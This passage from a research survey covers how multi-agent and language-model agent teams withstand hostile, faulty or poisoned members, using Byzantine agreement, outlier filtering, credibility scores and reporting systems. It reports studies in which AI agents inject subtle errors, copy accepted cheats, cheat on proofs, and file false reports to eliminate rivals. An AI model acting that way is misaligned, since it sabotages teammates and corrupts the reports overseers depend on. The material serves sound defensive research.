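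A designer who knows the chance *h* that the team has a hostile member can do better. The joint plan's average reward is 10 × (1 − *h*), which is more than the fallback's 6 when *h* is below 40%. Observing the members before choosing is better still. If observation doesn't reduce the reward and always identifies a hostile member, the team can use the joint plan when everyone is honest and the fallback otherwise, for an average of 10 − 4*h*.

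| Chance of a hostile member | Joint plan | Fallback | Observe first | Gain from observing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 6 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 6 | 6 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Observation helps most at 40%, where the team has no other reason to prefer one plan to the other.

In a repeated task, the team can learn how its members behave by trusting them at first. If a team plays ten rounds, starting with the joint plan and switching permanently to the fallback after the first failure, an honest team collects 100. A hostile member does the most damage by striking in the first round, which leaves the team with 0 + 9 × 6 = 54. If the hostile member waits until the last round, the team collects 90. This rule guarantees at least 54, only 6 less than using the fallback throughout, and its average is higher than the fallback's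 as long as *h* is below 87%.

The rule works only if the team can see the failure and survive it. It also lowers the score of an honest team whose joint plan sometimes fails by chance. If the plan fails in one round out of twenty, the team averages about 88 points with this rule, compared with 95 if it never switched.

### Training against a learned adversary

The most direct way to find a robust policy is to train an adversary against the team, train the team against that adversary, and repeat. Gleave and colleagues tried one cycle with their runner. The original adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first originally had. The training had removed the runner's confusion, but the new adversary could still win by physically tripping it.

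The runner also lost its skill against normal opponents when it trained only against the adversary. Training against both kinds of opponent reduced this problem, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Similarly, a team that always trains with a hostile member may learn to use the fallback even when every member is honest.

The game of Go provides a longer test of this defence. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that defeated KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. KataGo's developers then added positions from this attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) trained new adversaries, one of which used a different weakness to win 91% of its games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. That adversary won less often when KataGo searched more moves ahead. Each round of KataGo's training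 had covered the attacks already known at the time.

Researchers have responded with adversaries that expose teams to a wider range of failures. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains teams against coordinated attacks on several members. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) targets cooperation. Its adversary repeatedly divides the team into two groups and tries to stop one from seeing or influencing the other, so the members have to learn to manage when coordination partly fails. Teams trained this way withstood a variety of attacks better than teams trained with earlier methods. They also did better when some members were missing, which is encouraging because the adversary had never removed a member during training.

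### Treating honesty as a hidden type

A team that prepares for hostile members still has to decide how much to trust each member. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives every agent a hidden type, honest or hostile, which stays the same for a whole episode. Agents have a prior belief about one another's types and update it from what they observe.

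Suppose the prior chance of a hostile member is 10%, and a hostile member leaves its agreed position in 80% of rounds while an honest one does so in 10%. By Bayes' rule, each departure multiplies the odds of hostility by 8. The first departure raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. That is above the 40% threshold, so the team should switch to the fallback. If the suspect then keeps its position in the next round, the probability falls to 16% and the team can return to the joint plan, which the rule of switching permanently after one failure would not allow.

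Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that optimise for the prior alone. A team that only knows the 10% figure picks one policy for every case, so it keeps using the joint plan even while a hostile member ruins it. Li and colleagues prove that a team that updates its beliefs eventually does at least as well against the worst adversary as one that doesn't. The proof assumes that beliefs converge on the truth, which requires hostile members to behave differently from honest ones. If a hostile member behaves perfectly until one decisive moment, the team can't learn that it is hostile before it strikes.

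An agent cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly because it has no access to the other agents' policies. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate each member's type from an agent's observations. They know the true types during training, but this information is not available when the network is used afterwards.

The method was tested in a simple matrix game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft II battle of four soldiers against three. In each test, an adversary was trained to control one member of the already trained team. The belief-based team scored about as well as a team that was told who the adversary was, and it cooperated as well as ordinary teams when nobody was hostile. Across several kinds of disturbance, it beat the other methods by an average of about 6% in the first two games and 25% in StarCraft II.

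The battles also show how a hostile member exploits trust. In a team trained on the prior alone, two wounded soldiers retreated when they saw the adversary advance, apparently mistaking this for help, and left a weaker ally exposed. The belief-based team kept concentrating its fire and protecting its wounded. Every test had exactly one adversary, so these results do not show how the method copes with several that support each other's deception.

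### Finding suspects and cutting their messages

Once a team has identified a suspect, the other members can ignore it. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tests this in a simulated road network, where each agent controls the traffic lights at one junction and has learned which neighbours' information to use.

The detector scores each agent on two kinds of evidence. It sorts the agents' observations into eight typical traffic situations, then maps which action each agent takes in each situation and what it does next. An agent stuck on one action has an unusually simple map. The detector also uses the communication system's estimates of how useful each link between neighbours is. A standard method for finding outliers then ranks the agents by how much they differ from the rest.

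Murimi tested four kinds of misconduct, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the agents affected. The table gives the average chance that a randomly chosen bad agent ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5. The simple check only looks for agents with unusual observations.

| Misconduct | Combined evidence, 25 agents | Combined evidence, 100 agents | Simple check, 100 agents |
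|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed traffic readings | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Random noise in readings | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Always the same action | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Several agents acting together | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The detector worked well in the large network against agents that changed their actions, probably because it had more honest agents for comparison. It did little better than guessing against agents with bad readings, and the simple check beat it there. The evidence from the communication system scored 0.34 on its own in the large network, which means that honest agents usually ranked as more suspicious than bad ones.

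The detector made many mistakes even at its best score, 0.98, which it reached with ten bad agents among 100. Murimi told it to flag ten agents, and on average between seven and eight of those were bad. Cutting off all ten would silence two or three honest agents and leave as many bad ones connected. In real use, nobody would know how many agents to flag.

Cutting the suspects' messages did not reliably help. It missed the success criteria Murimi had set beforehand, and in one condition with random noise it made traffic significantly worse. One likely reason is that a bad junction still controls its own lights, so it can cause a traffic jam without sending any messages. Honest agents that the detector flags by mistake also lose information they need. Resilient averaging, which discards extreme reports, does not require identifying suspects, but it cannot undo harmful actions either.

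### What 82,620 experiments found

Most of these methods were tested on the kind of attack they were designed for. The 2025 study by Li and colleagues covers a much wider range. They trained teams for 18 tasks with robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. For each task they compared 34 training configurations, with five random starting points each, and tested every team in 27 ways: once undisturbed, then once for robustness and once for resilience under each of 13 disturbances.

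Six of the disturbances affected observations, six affected actions and one changed the environment, for example by altering an object's mass. The disturbances to observations and actions were random, chosen to do the most immediate harm, or learned by an adversary. Each affected either all the agents slightly or one agent more strongly.

Robustness to one disturbance mostly carried over only to similar ones, such as when both affected observations. Training a team to withstand a small disturbance of every member may therefore not prepare it for a large disturbance of one. This matters for hostile members because a designer may add a little noise to every agent in training and expect the team to withstand a single saboteur.

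Such claims can be uncertain, as two studies led by Li show. The 2023 paper reports that the belief-based method also resisted disturbed observations, which were not part of its training, but the 2025 paper describes the method as still vulnerable to them.

Ordinary training choices mattered more than the learning algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. The table lists the clearest effects and the researchers' explanations. The critic is the part of the training system that estimates the team's expected reward.

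| Training choice | Usual effect | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best version of the team instead of the last | Helped | Robustness keeps changing after normal performance has levelled off |
| Letting the critic learn faster than the policies | Helped | The policies learn from more settled estimates |
| Leaky ReLU units in the neural network instead of ReLU | Helped | Units that were inactive in training are less likely to cause sudden errors |
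| One shared network for all agents | Hurt | Agents with different jobs need different policies |
| GAE, a common way of judging how good an action was | Hurt | Its estimates suffer when rewards are rare and variable |
| PopArt, which rescales rewards | Hurt | Rescaling is unnecessary when rewards are stable |

Sharing a network did help teams whose members all had the same job. Picking the best settings for each task raised robustness by an average of 35% and resilience by 60%. The same settings raised the robustness of an existing robust training method by 66%.

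Those gains are probably overstated. Li and colleagues chose the best settings using the same measures they used to report the improvement. They also defined the "best version" of a team partly by its robustness, so keeping that version could not make the combined score worse. The study is still good evidence that comparing two defences means little unless both were tuned equally carefully.

### Security regret

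A deployed team can keep learning from its results, but those results depend on what a hostile member has chosen to do so far. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) analyses what such a team can learn. In its model, an unknown but fixed group of members sees the team's plan and can secretly replace its own part. The team sees its plan, the reward and the new situation, but not what each member actually did.

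Let v* be the highest return that any policy can guarantee. In episode *k*, the team uses policy π_k, which guarantees W(π_k), and its expected return against what the hostile members actually do is m_k. Over many episodes, Sun and Wang define the security regret as the sum of v* − W(π_k). It splits into two parts:

sum of [v* − W(π_k)] = sum of [v* − m_k] + sum of [m_k − W(π_k)]

The first part on the right is how far the team's actual returns fall short of the best guarantee. The second, the response gap, is how much lower the hostile members could have made those returns.

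Suppose a team with a hostile member uses the joint plan from the earlier example in 100 episodes, and the hostile member never strikes. The team earns 10 each time, which is 400 more in total than the fallback would have earned, so the first part is −400. But the plan guarantees nothing, so the response gap is 1,000 and the security regret is 600. Security regret therefore measures how exposed the team was, even when it lost nothing.

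The team cannot calculate the response gap, because it never sees the attacks that the hostile member held back. Sun and Wang prove that this can make safety impossible to learn. In rough outline, they consider a team that chooses between two routes, each of which pays 6 in every episode as long as the hostile member does nothing. One route is safe, but on the other the hostile member could reduce the payment to 0 at any time. If it never does, the team sees the same results whichever route is safe, so the team cannot learn which one is safe by any method. Over 100 episodes, a team that uses each route half the time has a security regret of 300. Any other way of choosing has at least as much regret in one of the two cases.

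Designers therefore cannot use a long record of good returns to certify that a team is safe from a hidden attacker. The theorem does not rule out other evidence, which designers can gather if they can inspect the routes, or control a member and make it attack. If a trained adversary reduces the team's return to 4 in such a test, the guaranteed return is at most 4, but a better adversary might reduce it further.

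Sun and Wang also describe a learning method whose average security regret shrinks towards zero if the hostile members always respond in the most harmful way. The team can thus learn to defend itself from an attacker that strikes at every opportunity, but not from one that holds back. The guarantee is still far from practical use. For two agents with two actions each, one situation and one step per episode, their formula gives no useful guarantee until about five million episodes. The method also needs a planning step for which they give no efficient algorithm.

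### Poisoning a whole population

All these defences assume that most members learned their policies properly. *Poisoning the Well* (Bector, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker outside the population that interferes with training itself. The attacker picks a single behaviour that would normally be a poor choice and tries to make every learner adopt it, with as little change to the environment as possible.

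The experiments used small simulated landscapes in which agents learned to find the shortest path to a goal. In some populations, each agent learned alone in its own copy of the landscape. In others, the agents shared a landscape and learned either only from each other or also on their own.

The attack succeeded against all three kinds of population. Even in groups of 10 and 20 agents that combined both kinds of learning, the agents came to prefer the attacker's chosen action in roughly 80% or more of the relevant situations. An attack prepared on three agents also worked on 20, though less well if the agents shared a landscape. Bector and colleagues tested only populations whose agents were all of the same type, and none that agents could join or leave.

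A poisoned population has no honest majority to outvote or expel the bad members. A detector that looks for outliers would miss the bad agents because they have all learned the same wrong behaviour, and it might instead flag the one agent that escaped the attack.

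## Filtering messages and choosing who listens to whom

A group can limit the effect of lies without knowing who is lying. Its members can compare what they hear from different sources and act only on claims that enough sources support. The number of honest members this requires depends on whether a liar can tell different members different things.

### Agreement when some members lie

A majority vote still works with a few liars as long as everyone sees the same votes. Suppose five agents choose between plans A and B by private message. Two honest agents prefer A, two prefer B, and the fifth is hostile. It tells the first pair that it votes for A and the second pair that it votes for B. Each honest agent then counts three votes to two for its own plan, so the group splits.

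Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), reduce the problem of reaching agreement in a group with traitors to that of sending a single order. A commander sends the order to several lieutenants, and any of them, or the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. A group that can do this can also hold a vote. Each member takes a turn as commander to announce its vote, so all loyal members count the same votes.

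Three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
- The commander is the traitor and gave the two lieutenants different orders.

Lieutenant 1 cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells it to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

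A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other which order they received, and each follows the majority of the three orders. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same decision.

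A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. Three generals cannot tolerate one traitor, but if some method worked for 3f members, they could do so by each simulating f of those members. An honest majority is therefore not enough. A group with three liars, for example, needs at least seven honest agents to guarantee agreement.

The protection requires many messages, because members must also relay what others told them, and then relay the relays. Lamport and colleagues' method takes 9 messages to settle one order in a group of four, 156 in a group of seven with up to two traitors, and 3,609 in a group of ten with up to three.

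Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good decision. If the five agents use this method, they all count the same votes, but the hostile agent still decides which plan wins. Lamport and colleagues accept this because neither plan can be called bad when the honest members are almost evenly divided.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the one-third limit. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, and the lieutenants will catch a commander who signs two different orders as soon as they compare them. But a signature proves only who sent a message, so a group that uses signatures can still agree on something false.

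### Averaging without the extremes

Agents often need to agree on a number, such as a meeting point or an estimate, when each of them can talk only to its neighbours in a network. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, designed a method for this that uses only local information. It is called W-MSR, for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced". Each agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours are lying. *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* gives the steps of each round:

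1. The agent compares its neighbours' values with its own.
2. It discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It discards the F lowest values below its own in the same way.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose an agent's value is 0.5, its honest neighbours report 0.4, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6, and a hostile neighbour reports 1.0. With F = 1, the agent discards the highest and lowest reports, 1.0 and 0.4, and averages the other three with its own value to get 0.525. A plain average of all six values would be 0.583.

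The difference grows with repetition. The table assumes that all six agents receive each other's messages and that the hostile agent reports 1.0 in every round.

| Round | Honest agents, plain averaging | Honest agents, W-MSR |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.500 to 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.653 | 0.520 to 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.919 | 0.525 |
| 20 | 0.987 | 0.525 |

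Under plain averaging, the honest agents move a sixth of the remaining distance towards the hostile agent's value in each round, so a single agent that keeps repeating a false value eventually brings all the others to it. Under W-MSR, the honest agents settle within the range of their own starting values. An agent with at most F lying neighbours discards any false value outside the range of values that honest agents hold.

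The liar that reports 1.0 still has some influence on the honest agents, who start with an average of 0.5 and end at 0.525. A subtler liar that always reports 0.6 moves them slightly further, to about 0.529, because one agent keeps the false value in the first round.

W-MSR also needs a well-connected network. Suppose two camps of five agents start at 0 and 1, and each agent has only one neighbour in the other camp. With F = 1, every agent discards that neighbour's value as an extreme, so the camps never agree, even if nobody is lying. To prevent this, the network must satisfy a condition on its links called robustness. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with enough neighbours outside it. Having 2F + 1 such neighbours is enough, because even if F of them lie and the agent discards F others, one honest outside value remains.

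*Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) assumes that compromised agents know the whole network and the other agents' intentions, while honest agents know only what they hear locally. However, a designer has to know enough about the network to check its robustness, and no known method can check this quickly for every large network.

### Learning over corrupted links

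Discarding extreme values can itself cause errors when agents learn from each other. In distributed Q-learning, each agent sees only its own costs, and the agents exchange value estimates to find the policy with the lowest average cost for the group. An agent with unusually high costs sends extreme values even when it reports them honestly. If the others discard these values while it keeps using theirs, the group minimises an average that gives too little weight to that agent's costs.

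*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) instead has agents check each message against copies of it. Every agent sends its estimate to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. An agent accepts an estimate only if it receives at least 3F + 1 identical copies, where F is the number of links an attacker can corrupt at a time. One corrupted link can give false values to the agents at both ends, so up to 2F agents may pass on a false estimate. The attacker can corrupt another F copies on the way to the receiver. At most 3F copies can therefore be false, so a value with 3F + 1 identical copies must be genuine.

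In a simulation, ten agents learned which pair of robots to assign to each of six tasks, while an attacker replaced the values on one link per round with 10,000. The new method found the best pair for all six tasks, and an earlier method that discards extreme values found it for only two. The earlier method could easily discard a value of 10,000, so its mistakes probably came from also discarding honest values.

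Lee and Panagou prove that their method reaches the optimal policy, and their network condition is quick to check. But the proof assumes that every agent is honest and only the links are under attack. A hostile agent could send the same false estimate to all its neighbours, so every copy would match. The method also needs a very dense network. Any two agents must share either no neighbours or at least 6F + 1, counting themselves if they are linked. The simulated network, built for F = 1, had 42 of its 45 possible links.

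### Faulty agents in language-model teams

Language-model agents usually exchange text, which a group cannot average, and they often have different jobs. The team's designer can still choose who reads whose work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared three arrangements, using the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They tested two existing systems for each arrangement on writing code, solving maths problems, translating and judging texts.

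One agent in each team was faulty, and the other agents did not know this. The researchers either rewrote the faulty agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors into about a fifth of the lines.

| Structure | How messages travel | Average loss, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent compares the work of several others | 5.5 |
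| Flat | All agents talk to each other | 10.5 |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer. In a linear team, if one agent makes an error, the next may see only that faulty answer.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure, because the systems also differed in size, roles and instructions. Coding was the most fragile task, with an average loss of 22.6 points compared with 4.7 for translation. One linear and one flat system did only coding, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. The faulty agent in the hierarchical systems was a debater or a solver, never the agent that gave the final verdict. In two of the other systems, corrupting the agent that gave the instructions did more damage than corrupting the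 one that carried them out, so a hierarchy is a good defence only if the agent at the top is honest.

Extra checking recovered most of the accuracy lost to a faulty agent. In one linear team, a faulty coder reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling every agent to challenge the work it received raised accuracy to 70.7%, adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages raised it to 74.4%, and doing both raised it to 75.0%. The inspector would be an obvious target for an attacker because it can change every message, whereas having every agent challenge its inputs does not rely on any single agent.

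Much depends on the wording of a message. Agents in all six systems could accept faulty code when a comment in it claimed that somebody had already corrected the bug. However, an obvious error sometimes improved the result, because a teammate asked for a correction and the team then found an older error too.

Later work searched automatically for better structures. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 10 to 20 agents discuss a question for three rounds and then vote. In each round, every agent had the same chance of giving a random answer. The researchers raised this chance from 0 to 100% and compared the average accuracy with that of an undisturbed group. They call the result resilience, although it measures accuracy lost during the disturbance rather than recovery afterwards.

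Groups with more agents and more links generally lost less. Zhou and colleagues then trained a model to design networks with a fixed number of links, and adapted each agent's instructions to its position. With ten agents and ten links, the groups scored 0.81 on maths problems, against 0.79 for the best alternative. In one of their networks, every agent had the same number of links, while a competing method connected many agents to a single hub.

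This finding is compatible with the advantage of hierarchies because the two studies disturbed different agents. A central agent helps if it is reliable, as the top agents were in the tests by Huang and colleagues. If every agent is equally likely to fail, a team with a hub loses more when the hub fails.

The agents' instructions may have mattered as much as the network's structure. A method that designed the network but did not change the instructions scored 0.49 in the same maths test, while methods that improved the instructions and used a random network scored about 0.76 to 0.79. The gap was much smaller on chess problems.

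### Giving agents different weights

Instead of fixing who listens to whom in advance, a team can adjust each agent's influence as it works. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a score that starts at 0.5. After every question, a judge rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The new score is

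old score × (1 + η × contribution × rating)

where η sets how fast scores change. Suppose η is 0.2 and an agent is responsible for half of a completely wrong answer. Its score falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and after ten such answers it is 0.17. An agent that contributed nothing keeps its score. When the team combines its members' answers, those with higher scores count for more.

In the main experiments, three of the five agents were hostile, well above the limit of one third. The scores still improved accuracy in nearly all tests, for example from 65% to 75.5% on school maths problems with one model. But the group had outside help that the generals lack, since the judge and the agent that combined the answers were both trustworthy. If the scores depended on members' reports about each other, hostile members could lie in those too.

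The results were also less impressive in some other comparisons. On a multiple-choice test of maths and statistics, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile. Simpler methods never exceeded 24%, but guessing among the four options would give 25%. On the school maths problems, a plain majority vote did better than the scores, even against a hostile majority. The vote could still produce the right answer because hostile agents sometimes switched to it, partly after honest ones persuaded them. A hostile majority that never switched could have won every vote.

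When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the judge with a weaker model, the best result on the school maths problems fell by 54%. The usual judge also struggled with code. On 50 programming problems, a single agent scored 32% before talking to its team, while the full system scored 12% to 16%. The researchers acknowledge that a judge good enough to fix this might do better answering the questions itself.

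### Asking the same agent again

Credibility scores need a series of past answers, but a team can also test a single answer by asking for it several times. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, add a little random noise to an agent's inputs, repeat the question, discard the most extreme answers and average the rest. They start with a few repetitions and add more if the answers vary.

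This gives a guarantee against small disturbances. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, an agent's most likely decision has probability p and the next most likely has probability q, false information cannot change which decision is most likely as long as it shifts the inputs by less than

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.1, p is 90% and q is 10%, r is about 0.13. A neighbour that reports 0.6 instead of 0.5 stays within this limit, but one that reports 1.0 does not.

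Hu and colleagues tested the method on ten GPT-3.5 agents in a ring, each trying to agree on a number between 0 and 1 with its two neighbours. Malicious agents shifted the others' final numbers by an average of 0.125. With repeated questions, the average shift fell to 0.013.

W-MSR would be little use in a ring, because an agent with only two neighbours may discard both. Smoothing compares each agent's answers with each other, so it needs no extra neighbours. This also makes it better at removing erratic errors than deliberate lies. An agent that makes up a number by mistake will probably give a different one next time, but a liar can keep repeating the same false number.

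### Suspending agents instead of removing them

A team can also stop listening to an agent that performs badly. Many systems remove such agents permanently to save computation, but Lee, Yun and colleagues found that an agent that makes a mistake may recover after reading better answers. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each agent one of three states. An active agent answers as usual. An agent on standby gives no new answers, but the others can still read a summary of its last one, and it may become active again. A terminated agent takes no further part in the task.

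A small neural network learns when to change an agent's state. It tended to suspend agents whose answers looked unreliable and to bring them back when their neighbours' messages became more consistent. Over six sets of questions, teams running on Llama 3 8B averaged 66.2%, against 63.9% for a method that removes agents permanently. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 90.2% and 88.8%.

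The small but fairly consistent gain suggests that permanent removal wastes some useful agents. The teams had at most five members, and none was hostile in the main tests. A hostile agent on standby would keep some influence through its summary and could return later, so permanent removal may still be better once a member is clearly hostile.

### When every agent makes the same mistake

Most of these methods work best if honest agents make their mistakes independently. Suppose a team of five agents follows the majority, and each agent is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, three or more of them are wrong on the same question only 5.8% of the time. If all the agents are wrong on the same questions, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, however many agents vote.

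The table also includes an intermediate case. On half of the questions, all the agents give the same answer, which is wrong 20% of the time, and on the other half their errors are independent.

| Agents | Independent errors | Shared errors on half of the questions | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.2% | 20% |

With shared errors on half of the questions, no team can get below 10%, however large it is.

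Copies of one model are likely to share many errors because they learned from the same data. Huang and colleagues observed debates in which the agents kept repeating themselves because they all ran on the same model, and inserting an error sometimes broke the loop. Agents can even share misconduct, as Vaid's did when they copied a cheat that had been accepted.

The experiments on team structure largely avoid the problem of shared errors. Zhou and colleagues made each agent fail independently and answer at random when it failed, so wrong answers rarely matched. Huang and colleagues introduced errors into only one agent at a time. These results show how well a structure handles isolated failures, but a structure with more links could also spread a shared error faster.

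Shared errors undermine the classical guarantees too. A group of sixteen can tolerate five Byzantine members. If twelve of the sixteen agents are copies of one model and a single document misleads them all, the group has twelve faulty members. W-MSR would then discard the correct values as outliers.

Using different models helps only if they fail on different questions. A designer can check this by giving the team questions with known answers. If five agents are each wrong 20% of the time, but their majority is wrong on 13% of the questions instead of the 6% expected from independent errors, voting has lost about half of its benefit. The test should also include misleading documents and messages, because some errors may appear only under attack.

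### The cost of ignoring a minority

A filter that removes unusual messages also removes the honest ones among them. Suppose six agents estimate a danger on a scale from 0 to 1. Five report 0.5, but the sixth has a better view and correctly reports 0.9. Under W-MSR with F = 1, the other five discard its value and stay at 0.5. The sixth discards one of their values and moves to 0.58, then to about 0.52 in the next round, so no agent still holds the correct estimate.

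Zhang and colleagues' method has a similar bias. Part of its training penalises a team for keeping agents active when their messages differ from the average of the active agents. Such a difference is a reasonable sign of an invented fact if most agents are right, but the penalty also counts against an agent that is the only one to notice a mistake. The honest agents' early warnings in Vaid's teams showed that such agents can be valuable.

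Whether to discard an unusual report depends on how often such reports are false and on what each mistake would cost. Let d be the share of unusual reports that are false, h the cost of accepting a false one and b the cost of ignoring a true one. Discarding is better if

d × h > (1 − d) × b, or d > b / (b + h)

If ignoring a true warning does four times as much harm as accepting a false one, the group should discard unusual reports only if more than 80% of them are false. At exactly 80%, either choice does an average of 0.8h of harm per report, where h is the harm from accepting a false warning. Checking each report is then better if the check is reliable and uses resources worth less than 0.8h. Checking code may only require running a test, but checking an estimate of danger may require another agent to go and look.

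## Reporting, reputation and removal

A filter limits what a hostile member can achieve with messages, but it can't stop that member from over-fishing, stealing or corrupting data. To prevent that, the group has to act against the member. Somebody must notice and report the violation, somebody must check the report, and somebody must impose a penalty, which may be removal. If members report a third of violations and can prove half their reports, only one violation in six leads to a penalty. A hostile member can also turn the procedure against honest members by filing false reports, judging cases dishonestly or attacking whoever complains.

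### Who pays for punishment

In peer punishment, one member penalises an offender directly and takes a loss to do so. Suppose an offender would make each of four other members lose 1 point a round for ten rounds, and any of the four can stop it at the start by giving up 3 points. A member that does this ends up 7 points better off than if nobody acts. But it would be 10 points better off if somebody else acted, so each member has a reason to wait.

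If the four decide at the same time and each waits with probability q, a member that waits loses 10 points when the other three also wait, which happens with probability q³. A member that punishes always loses 3. The two choices are equally good when 10q³ = 3, so q is about 0.67, and the chance that nobody punishes is 20%. With forty possible punishers, that chance rises to 29%.

Language models differ in how willing they are to support enforcement. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues' summary of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models often avoided an institution that could sanction its members and left others to contribute to the common good, while some other models joined the institution and cooperated. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also describe a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than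 costly sanctions or a court.

A group can leave enforcement to the platform's operator, so that members only have to report misconduct. Reporting is less burdensome than punishing, but it may expose the reporter to revenge. It also achieves nothing if nobody acts on the complaints, as happened in the Google DeepMind swarm that cheated on its proofs.

### False reports

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied reporting among agents that compete with each other. They used three environments, each with its own rules of conduct:

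- Marketing agents write social media posts and earn a point for every vote from 64 simulated users. They must not make deceptive claims.
- Chatbots answer the same request in pairs, and the one that more of five simulated users prefer earns a point. They must not produce harmful content or violate privacy.
- Fishing agents share a lake and see one another's catches. They must fish sustainably and report honestly.

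Half of the agents in every population were bad. In some runs, the bad agents had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. In others, they were told to win at all costs. One stronger version of this instruction hinted that they could misuse the reporting system, and another openly told them to. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt repeated every setting eight times.

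At first, any report immediately removed its target, which then earned nothing more. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the retrained agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the retrained agents to misuse reports. Some of them, but none of the good agents, reasoned explicitly that a report could eliminate a competitor.

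At the lake, the retrained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this difference reflects strategy. When agents compete for votes or customers, removing any rival leaves more for everyone else, whereas at the lake agents gain most by removing those that take too many fish. Agents instructed to win at all costs were less discriminating, and their false reports eliminated most of the fishing population within three rounds.

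### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared this first procedure, which they call Naive, with four others:

- Checked: a small language model examines the target's recent actions and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation.
- Backfire: the same check takes place, but a reporter whose report fails it is removed.
- RepVote: each report counts in proportion to the reporter's reputation, and a check takes place only when the total against a target is high enough.
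- EscRepVote: this works like RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more reputation than the last.

The score compares how fast a procedure removes violators with how fast it removes other agents. Random removal scores 1, and a procedure that always removes violators at three times the rate of other agents scores 3. The table gives the scores for retrained bad agents, then the lowest and highest scores across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

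| Procedure | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Checking reports helped in almost every setting, but under Checked a false reporter faces no penalty and can try again in the next round. Backfire did best against chatbots with explicit orders to misuse reports, because those that lied often were soon removed. It did worse than random removal against the retrained chatbots. It also expels good agents that make an honest mistake or whose accurate report the checker wrongly rejects.

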